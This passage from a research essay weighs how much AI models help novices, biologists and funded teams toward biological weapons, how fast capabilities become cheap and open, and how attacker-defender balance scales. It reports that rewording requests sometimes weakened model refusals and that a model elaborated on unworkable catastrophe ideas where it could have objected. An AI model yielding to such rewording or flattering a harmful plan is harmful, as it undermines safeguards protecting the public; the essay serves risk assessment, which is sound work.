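Part of the problem was how people used the models. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have used one to judge, for example, whether cells looked healthy. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a movement rather than just describe it. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it was less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

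### Novices at a computer

In tests done on a computer ("in silico") rather than in a laboratory, the same generation of models helped novices a great deal. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which the laboratory participants could also use. The age of the models therefore explains little of the gap between 4.16 and 1.42.

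A better explanation is that the participants were doing different tasks. Zhang's novices received a well-formed question and had to produce an answer. Hong's novices had to work out which question to ask, notice when the answer was wrong, and then do days of hands-on work before finding out whether it had succeeded. Zhang's computer-based study measured how much AI improves performance on a few steps in the chain described in the last section.

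On three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The comparison favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. There were also few participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 with scientific training mostly did one programming task each. Some participants found a few of the questions online.

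The models also often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them, so novices failed to get or recognise the best answers available. People may well get better at using AI, in which case the same model would become more useful to novices over time. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information.

### Trained biologists and funded teams

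A biologist with a doctorate is better able to spot bad advice and already knows how to work in a laboratory. No trial as large as Hong's has tested such people in the laboratory, but Anthropic has tested them on a written task. For the system card that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists without experience of weapons work 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail.

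| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical errors notable. The groups were small, and those using Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days while the others had three, so the apparent drop in performance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may not be real. Even a perfect procedure would leave laboratory work that experts find difficult.

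In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. When a participant proposed an idea that couldn't work, the model tended to elaborate on it instead of objecting. Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists question the model. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median specialist rated its help at 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

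Models from other companies show similarly mixed results. SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that they outscored all the human experts on written tests of biological knowledge. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix failing experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average about 22% on questions in their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg.

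Three of SecureBio's biologists then spent about 22 hours in conversation with the models. SecureBio concluded that the models probably offered limited help to novices, because their answers kept moving from practical detail to general ideas, but that they might help an experienced person find the bottlenecks in a project and choose a direction. The conclusion about novices depends on the models' refusals, which are a safeguard rather than a limit on capability. SecureBio found that rewording a request sometimes weakened the refusals. Anyone could retrain an open-weight model with the same knowledge to remove them altogether.

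Anthropic's later models came closer to its second threshold, which concerns new weapons and well-funded teams. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 fell short in September because it could not stand in for rare experts. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

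*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the newest results, from November. Teams had 16 hours to work on problems involving either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without Claude Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report, with this model or any earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still overrated the novelty of minor changes and misjudged which technical details mattered.

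### Why a test can rule danger out more easily than in

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so every test described here uses a substitute task, which is usually easier. A model that fails an easier task will almost certainly fail the real one, but a model that passes may or may not succeed at it. Ho and Berg make this point about written tests, where low scores are a good sign that a model adds little risk but high scores are "highly ambiguous".

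Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose that experts think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and a harmless one would pass it 60% of the time, because the test measures knowledge that isn't sufficient for an attack. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.3%

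If it passes, the chance rises to

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 15%

Failing the test is nearly conclusive evidence that a model isn't dangerous, but passing it doesn't prove danger and barely changes the experts' assessment. Once every leading model passes, the test no longer provides reassurance.

Anthropic reached this position in May 2025, when it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for known weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that a notable gain in the company's planning trials contributed to the decision. Ho and Berg found the evidence of danger weak but the decision largely justified. A company that waited for proof would be treating ambiguous results as evidence of safety.

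Laboratory trials are harder to pass than written tests, so a failure in one is still informative. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that such trials are now necessary because models beat experts on most of the written tests. But the trials take longer than companies typically have between finishing a model and its planned release, which is days or a few weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

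The null result is out of date for frontier models, but it may remain useful for longer as evidence about a fixed level of capability. If novices got little practical help from the models of mid-2025, they should also get little from an equally capable model downloaded in 2028, provided nothing else changes. The trial therefore suggests that T, as defined in the first section, lies above the mid-2025 level for novices, although it had too few completions to rule out a moderate effect below that level.

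But the tools around a model can change. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not show what the models could do with better tools, such as simpler interfaces or links to automated laboratories. Researchers in Shanghai have since built a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into DNA experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, argues that such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. He adds that people in the Shanghai laboratory still set up the equipment, prepared the materials and repaired some failures, and that the study doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work there. If these laboratories spread without controls on who uses them, an old model could give enough help to someone it could not have helped in 2025.

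### A step or a slope

The absolute view is easiest to state if there is a capability level below which a model is useless to an attacker and above which it is enough. So far, the published results look more like gradual improvement. Newer models score higher on written tests and save more time, and trained biologists make fewer critical errors when using them. No published result identifies a particular model as the first that could enable an otherwise unsuccessful novice to succeed.

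A slope in one measure can still produce something close to a step in another. Anthropic's virus procedure works only if it contains none of the 18 critical errors. Suppose, for simplicity, that each error is equally likely and independent of the rest. If a procedure has e of them on average, the chance that it has none is

(1 − e/18)^18

| Average critical errors | Chance that a procedure has none |
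|---|---|
| 6.6 (biologists with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (biologists with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the mark Anthropic considers notable) | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 barely changes the number of usable procedures, but a further fall of about the same size would raise their share from under one in a hundred to about one in seven. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent and a skilled reader would catch some of them. The same pattern holds, though, for any task in which a single mistake causes failure. Graders who count only complete successes may see no change for years and then a rapid rise, which they could anticipate by counting errors.

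Mowshowitz has a related worry about the trials with teams. Each new model brings a modest improvement, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's methods would reveal in advance when someone will overcome the models' remaining weaknesses. He also wants the company to specify what result would have triggered the next threshold. MCNAIR's independent assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1 criticised the decision for relying on labour-intensive tests, which are hard to repeat often enough to catch a rapid rise in capability.

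The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expect the danger to rise gradually as AI helps novices more. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did a trillion dollars of damage. If a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. If half of those with AI completed them, it rose to 1.3%. A tenfold increase in novices' success therefore went with roughly a fourfold increase in the expected danger, with no sudden jump between these levels. These estimates are opinions from a group that had greatly overestimated the first trial's results, but they suggest that the forecasters see laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

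When risk rises gradually with capability, someone has to choose where to put the threshold, much as a government chooses a speed limit even though no particular speed makes driving suddenly deadly. The choice depends on how much risk people will accept, so two careful companies could pick different levels from the same evidence. A threshold chosen this way can still be absolute, but models just below it can't be assumed to be harmless.

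The level also depends on who is using the model, so the single T of the absolute test becomes a set of levels, T(a, w), one for each kind of attacker a and weapon w. A trained biologist needs less help than a novice to make the same virus, so a model should become sufficient for the biologist first. A funded team can buy equipment and recruit staff, but making a new weapon requires knowledge that hardly anyone has.

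| Attacker and aim | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Novice, known pathogen | No clear gain in the laboratory with models of mid-2025; large gains on computer-based tests; Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 can meaningfully help |
| Trained biologist, known pathogen | Better written procedures with models of 2026, all with critical errors; no large laboratory trial |
| Funded team, new weapon | Growing savings of time; low feasibility scores; Anthropic judges that its models don't yet replace rare experts |

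Anthropic's threshold requires that a model give novices meaningful help, and a person can receive a good deal of help and still fail. The company can therefore consider its models able to help novices even though biologists with doctorates, using a model only a few months older than Mythos 5.1, couldn't write a procedure free of critical errors. Anthropic has set the threshold below the level at which a model's help becomes enough, which leaves time to build safeguards. By that standard, a fixed level exists and models have reached it. None of the published trials shows that a model has reached the higher level, at which a novice with ordinary resources would probably succeed.

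### What a better trial would look like

The most useful next step would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030, so a result of 25% would be very surprising. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would be easier to interpret now that the first trial has established what novices can do without AI.

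A trial of the same size could probably detect a gain that large. If 6.6% succeed without AI and 21.6% with it, the standard formula gives about 65 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (with a one-sided test at the 5% level, as Hong and colleagues used). Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 250 people per group. For smaller effects, partial progress, such as the 22 stages, is a better measure than final success alone.

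The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the well-known written tests of biology, but it took a team of four more than a year, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to METR, adding another model is fairly simple once the participants are in place. Researchers could therefore test the rival views directly by giving one group the best current model, another the best open-weight model, and a third a model from 2025. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the best current model adds to what anyone can download. If the third group did much better than participants did with the same model in 2025, the model would have become more useful because people or tools had improved.

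Trials with only novices can't reveal the levels for more skilled groups. A fuller trial would also include biology graduates and small teams of specialists, each with and without AI, working on harmless stand-in tasks. Righetti considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the aim is something new, and the work needs closer oversight because even stand-in tasks could teach people something dangerous.

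He proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. He also proposes that companies decide beforehand which results would lead to which safeguards, and have the safeguards ready. The scheme assumes that a release can be at least partly reversed. If a trial finds that a model on a company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its filters the same week. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to come before the release.

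## How quickly a fixed level of capability becomes cheap

If a model reaches the level at which a novice with ordinary resources would probably succeed, the absolute view implies that the danger will grow as other models reach that level. It matters a great deal whether they take one year or ten.

A short formula gives a first estimate. Let C be the cost of reaching the level when somebody first does so, B the budget of some other person or organisation, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C/g^t, which equals the budget when

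t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Suppose reaching the level initially costs $100 million. The cost has to fall ten-thousandfold before someone with $10,000 can reach it. That takes 8.4 years if the cost falls threefold a year and 4 years if it falls tenfold a year.

| Budget | Years until affordable, g = 3 | Years until affordable, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 | 1 |
| $1 million | 4.2 | 2 |
| $100,000 | 6.3 | 3 |
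| $10,000 | 8.4 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 10.5 | 5 |

An error in the starting cost has little effect on the estimate. If the level cost $1 billion, every date would be 2.1 years later in one column and one year later in the other. An error in g matters more because it stretches or shrinks the whole timetable.

The number of actors who can afford the level depends on how budgets are distributed. If ten times as many actors have $1 million as have $10 million, ten times as many again have $100,000, and so on, the number who can afford it also grows by a factor of g each year. Real budgets are less regular, but the number would still grow roughly exponentially until almost everyone could afford it.

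However, no single value of g fits the formula, because people can gain access to a model in several ways, and the costs of these fall at different rates. They can pay a company to run a model for them, train their own, download one that somebody else has trained, or settle for one small enough to run on a home computer. Only some of these options let a user avoid the developer's safeguards.

### The price of running a model

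Most published figures concern the cost of running existing models. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) over about three years. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a given score fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

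The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. The rate starts at 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The average rate of 13-fold a year therefore understates how quickly a capability spreads at first, when defences are least ready. If the rate slowed steadily over those two years, the cost would fall about 350-fold in that time, compared with 169-fold at the average rate. If it then stayed at 4.7-fold a year, the full ten-thousandfold fall would take 4.2 years instead of 3.6.

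By other measures, prices fall far more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from companies' list prices per token, the fragments of words in which they measure usage. Adjusted for model quality, the index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 annually, between January 2025 and July 2026. Chips improve at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

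| What falls in cost | Factor per year | Years to fall ten-thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of computation on AI chips | 1.49 | 23 |
| List price per token, adjusted for quality | 1.7 | 18 |
| A benchmark score first reached two years ago | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| A benchmark score, on average | 13 | 3.6 |
| A benchmark score that is new | 75 | 2.1 |

An attacker would look for the cheapest model that works, so Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant than Zhu's index, which covers the whole market, including expensive models that nobody needs for an old task. This difference in coverage can't explain the whole gap between the two results, because even the lowest price per token among fairly capable models fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. The rest may come from the choice of tests, the period covered or changes in how many tokens a model needs per answer. Zhu had too little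 data on the cost of completing a task to check the 13-fold figure.

The choice of test alone makes a large difference to estimates of how quickly the cost of a fixed capability falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of a 24.5-fold annual fall for one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold annual fall for another.

In six of the nine older benchmarks that could be checked, Zhu also found signs that the questions had leaked into newer models' training data. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of the index it slowed the annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. A cheap model that has memorised the answers can reach an old score without the ability that score once indicated, so the cost of reaching a score may fall faster than the cost of the capability.

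Better chips account for little of the 13-fold annual fall in cost. If chips stopped improving and everything else continued, the cost would still fall about 8.7-fold a year, and the ten-thousandfold fall would take 4.3 years instead of 3.6. A government that slowed progress in chips would therefore delay the spread of an existing capability only a little, unless it also kept people from getting the chips already made.

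The price of running a model was probably never the obstacle for a novice who wants advice about a pathogen. At 30 cents a question, a thousand questions cost $300, which a determined attacker could have paid in January 2025. Falling prices matter more for work that requires running many copies of a model for days. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good point about competition for ordinary customers, but it does little to reduce concern about misuse, because lower prices at the leading companies don't matter to someone whose requests those companies refuse.

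### Training a model

People who train their own model don't depend on any other developer's permission or filters. Training a model is the most expensive route, but it too is getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. If the estimates are right, the compute needed for that score fell about elevenfold in half a year. However, Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and one pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend.

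Kimi K2.5 would also fall below a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute, yet it scores 22 points higher than the original GPT-4, which used about twice that much.

Repeating Moonshot's training run would take four million chip-hours and cost about $8 million, assuming a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Both assumptions are round numbers for illustration. By the formula, someone with $10,000 could afford the run after 2.9 years at g = 10 or 6.1 years at g = 3. These estimates leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, which together can cost more than the final run.

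A follower's costs are also lower because a leader has gone first. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI lists this as one reason small open models have improved so quickly. The falling cost of matching GPT-5 therefore doesn't show what it would cost to do so without learning from stronger models. If leading companies made it harder to copy their models' answers, g might fall for every developer behind them.

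### Downloading a model

Few people would spend millions training a model they could download for free. The formula is no use for downloads, because the cost of obtaining the parameters drops from out of reach to zero on the day somebody publishes them. The timing depends instead on how long after frontier models reach a given capability somebody publishes a model that matches it.

Epoch AI uses its index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best model in the world. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. Their previous estimate, published in October 2025, was three months for the period since January 2023.

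The method favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in as few as 5% of the statistical resamples. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models of September 2024, so an eight-point gain takes about seven months.

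The newest estimates of the lag are shorter, at least for the leading Chinese models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight release and the first public closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, but that lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

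Lags also differ between fields. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind on computer security tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at such tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

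| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI, computer security | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures depend on what companies choose to publish as well as what they can build. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped releasing their models' parameters, the lag would lengthen immediately.

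The true gap may be longer than the measured one. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so a capability may exist for months before the starting date used in any of these studies. This lengthens society's adaptation buffer only if the company tells the people who need to prepare.

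Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the general score of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September 2026. That same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help novices with known chemical and biological weapons. General scores are weak evidence about biology, but if K3.1 Pro is as good at biology as its score suggests, comparable help was available for download about two months later. Two months would be too short to build a vaccine factory or pass a law on DNA screening.

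### Running a model at home

Someone who has a model's parameters still needs hardware that can run it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up nearly 600 gigabytes when compressed to about half a byte each. The best gaming card of 2025, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 19 of them, costing about $47,000 at 2025 prices, just to hold the parameters. Kimi K3's parameters are also public, but the earlier K2 already had about a trillion, so K3 would need a similar machine unless Moonshot made it much smaller. Someone without such a machine could rent a server, but the rental company could ask who the customer is and close the account.

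A home computer like the one in the opening example reaches a given level of capability some time after the first downloadable model does. Epoch AI found that, up to August 2025, the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 performed as well as the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on one combined index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' votes.

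An RTX 5090's memory limits it to models of about 40 billion parameters, if some is kept as working memory for a fairly short conversation. Models that reason at length can produce answers of 20,000 tokens, which take up more than twice as much working memory and, by the same estimate, leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

Scores from 2026 suggest that the lag has stayed in the same range. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index. The best model in the world had passed 144 in March 2025, eleven months earlier. The estimate is rough because the margin of error spans about ten points and the score is for a version that Alibaba runs on its own machines. Compressing the model to fit on a gaming graphics card might make it slightly worse.

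The score also lies between those of Claude Opus 4 and o3, two of the models available to novices in the mid-2025 laboratory trial. By this measure, a computer that many teenagers own could, within a year, run a model about as capable as those in the trial. Those models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, so this is not alarming in itself. But if the lag remains eleven months, by about August 2027 a gaming card could run a model as capable as the September 2026 models, which Anthropic judged more useful to novices.

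### What the scores leave out

That date holds only if small models are as capable as their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. Such tuning does little to help a novice with a failed experiment, because the novice's question won't resemble anything in the benchmark.

A general index may also be a poor guide to biology. The lag in computer security has often been longer than the general one, and the lag in virology could be longer or shorter. A developer can leave dangerous biological information out of a model's training data with little effect on its general score. Further training on biology could also make a model with an ordinary general score unusually good at the subject. Small models can store fewer obscure facts, which matter more when diagnosing a failed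 experiment than when solving a mathematics problem, although a model that can search the scientific literature may not need to store as many.

Nobody knows how small a model can be and still give a novice enough help. In the formula, costs fall forever, but if the task needs some minimum number of parameters, t is infinite below a certain budget. Suppose the minimum is 400 billion parameters, which take up about 216 gigabytes after compression. Nvidia's best gaming card went from 24 gigabytes of memory to 32 in one generation. If memory keeps growing by a third each generation, a single card could hold the model after seven more generations. People could also buy several cards, or a computer with a different design. A minimum of this kind would therefore keep the capability off ordinary home computers for a long time, but would do little to stop a small company or a well-funded group.

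Developers have repeatedly matched old levels of performance with much smaller models, so it could be a mistake to assume that a capability won't fit in a smaller model than it needs today. The minimum model size for a particular task becomes known only if progress on shrinking it stops.

### Models built for biology

Evo 2, a more recent biological tool than AlphaFold, also did not need as much training compute as a frontier model. It was trained on DNA sequences instead of text and can generate new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, published the model's parameters in 2025. Training the largest version, with 40 billion parameters, took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the estimate for GPT-5. A 7-billion-parameter version is small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

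For tools like these, C was never close to $100 million, and there was no delay between the frontier and the public because the developers published the model themselves. Measuring how far open-weight chatbots trail closed ones would have given no warning. As a precaution, the Arc Institute did leave the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data.

Whether specialised biological tools, such as models that read and write DNA, lower the barrier to an attack depends on the attacker. A novice would hardly know how to use them. They are more relevant to a funded team that is trying to make something new and already has people with the skills to use them. General models could change this by operating the tools on a novice's behalf. A capability might then become widely available when a cheap general model learns to use a biological tool that has been public for years,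 even though neither would have been enough alone.

### Whether the leaders keep their lead

Researchers disagree about whether the leading developers' models will be far better or barely better than a model with a fixed level of capability by the time that model is cheap enough to run on a home computer.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue for convergence in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), where "meek" models are those built on a small computing budget. They start from a regularity in how language models learn. As training compute grows, a model's error in predicting text falls towards a minimum that no model can beat, and each further multiplication of compute removes a smaller amount of error. The part of the error that remains above the minimum is roughly proportional to

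1 / compute^α

With α at 0.15, a typical value, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the remaining error. Suppose that a leader always has a hundred times as much effective compute as a follower:

| | Follower's remaining error | Leader's remaining error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After both gain a hundredfold | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| After both gain another hundredfold | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

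The gap in error between the leader and the follower keeps halving even though the leader's advantage in compute stays the same. Spending more can't preserve the lead for long, because even a leader with no error would be ahead only by the follower's remaining error, which is also shrinking.

Rankings based on users' votes may make AI models look closer in capability than they are. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another in one such ranking in March 2026. The best model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, was 79 points behind Anthropic's, which means that voters preferred Anthropic's model only about 61% of the time. But most people ask chatbots fairly easy questions, and once several models answer these well, voters have little basis for choosing between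 them, even if one model is much better at hard problems.

Spending and capability scores support the opposing view. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI in 2030* calls more compute the key to progress. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Frontier models have been gaining 14 points a year on the general index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The lag of open-weight models was slightly longer in early 2026 than before. Any diminishing returns to compute of the kind Gundlach and colleagues describe have not yet shown up in these figures.

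Their argument assumes that models keep learning to predict the same kind of text, but developers now also train them to carry out long tasks, where a small difference in error rate can greatly change the chance of finishing. Suppose a follower makes a fatal mistake on 0.5% of steps and a leader on 0.25%. The follower would finish a 100-step task 61% of the time and the leader 78%. On a 1,000-step task, the figures are 0.7% and 8%, so the leader is about twelve times as likely to finish.

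Both sides could therefore be right about different tasks. Performance at writing a procedure for making a known pathogen has a ceiling, which is a procedure with no errors, so trailing models will eventually match the leading ones. Leading models can meanwhile pull further ahead on problems that no model could attempt before. If the frontier kept rising by 14 points a year and models that run on a home gaming card stayed eleven months behind, the gap would be about 13 points, which is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

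## Whether better-equipped defenders can cancel the threat from older models

If the best model that runs on a home computer is most of a year behind the frontier, defenders of hospitals, power grids and public health can have better AI than a novice attacker. According to the claim that better-equipped defenders cancel the threat, this lead makes older models harmless. According to the absolute view, the lead matters only once defenders have used it to improve the software, locks and medicines that an attacker would have to overcome. How much they can improve these, and how quickly, differs greatly between computer networks and biology.

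### Why more effort can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance between attackers and defenders can change as both spend more. Strategists had often described it as a fixed ratio. On that view, if an attacker needs three dollars for each dollar the defender spends, this holds whether the defender spends a million or a billion. One of the paper's counterexamples is a country building a wall along its border. A complete wall costs twice as much as half a wall but is far more than twice as effective, because an attacker can go around half a wall.

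They apply the same reasoning to flaws in software. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and repairs D. The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

S = A × (N − D) / N

provided neither side finds more than N. The table gives S for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender repairs | Attacker finds as many | Attacker finds half as many | Attacker always finds 10 |
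|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 5 |
| 70 | 21 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, extra effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A constant two-to-one lead for the defender halves the attacker's stock of flaws but doesn't prevent it from growing at first.

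An attacker who keeps the same old model is in the last column and loses ground from the start, as the frontier view predicts. But attackers can download newer models as developers publish them, and one who always uses the best open-weight model is closer to the middle column.

The expected number of usable flaws can also be misleading, because an attacker may need only one. If the attacker has found 30 of 100 flaws at random and the defender has repaired 90, the attacker has three usable flaws on average and at least one about 98% of the time. Even when the defender has repaired 99, the attacker has a 30% chance of knowing the last one.

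These figures assume that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggest that the flaws found by highly optimised tools may overlap more than those found by human researchers. In the extreme case, a newer model would find every flaw that an older one could. A defender who ran the newer model first and repaired everything it found would leave the older model no flaws to find, even if many harder ones remained. The frontier view is strongest in this case, because the defender only has to repair the flaws that the older model could find.

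Earlier evidence about human researchers suggested the opposite. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, so most repairs do little to stop attacks. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the most sophisticated study available in 2019 supported Rescorla but did not settle the question.

Their theory gives four conditions that are together enough to produce the pattern. Full protection of a point must stop an attack there, and a defender who spends enough must be able to protect every point. With less spending, some points must remain exposed. Finally, an attack must achieve something overall if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

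A ship defending itself against missiles probably doesn't meet the condition that a defender can protect every point, because its interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a solid wall. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile, and each side launches the same number. On average, the ship takes one hit from ten missiles and ten hits from a hundred, so more spending on both sides helps the attacker at every level.

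### An old model against a weak network

Defenders are better placed with software than with missiles, because a repair lasts. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its code, the flaw is gone for every organisation that installs the fix, however many people look for it, but organisations that don't install it remain vulnerable.

In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the parameters of its open-weight model Kimi K3, the British and American testing centres AISI and CAISI measured how far the model could get in attacking a weakly defended network. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model,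 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

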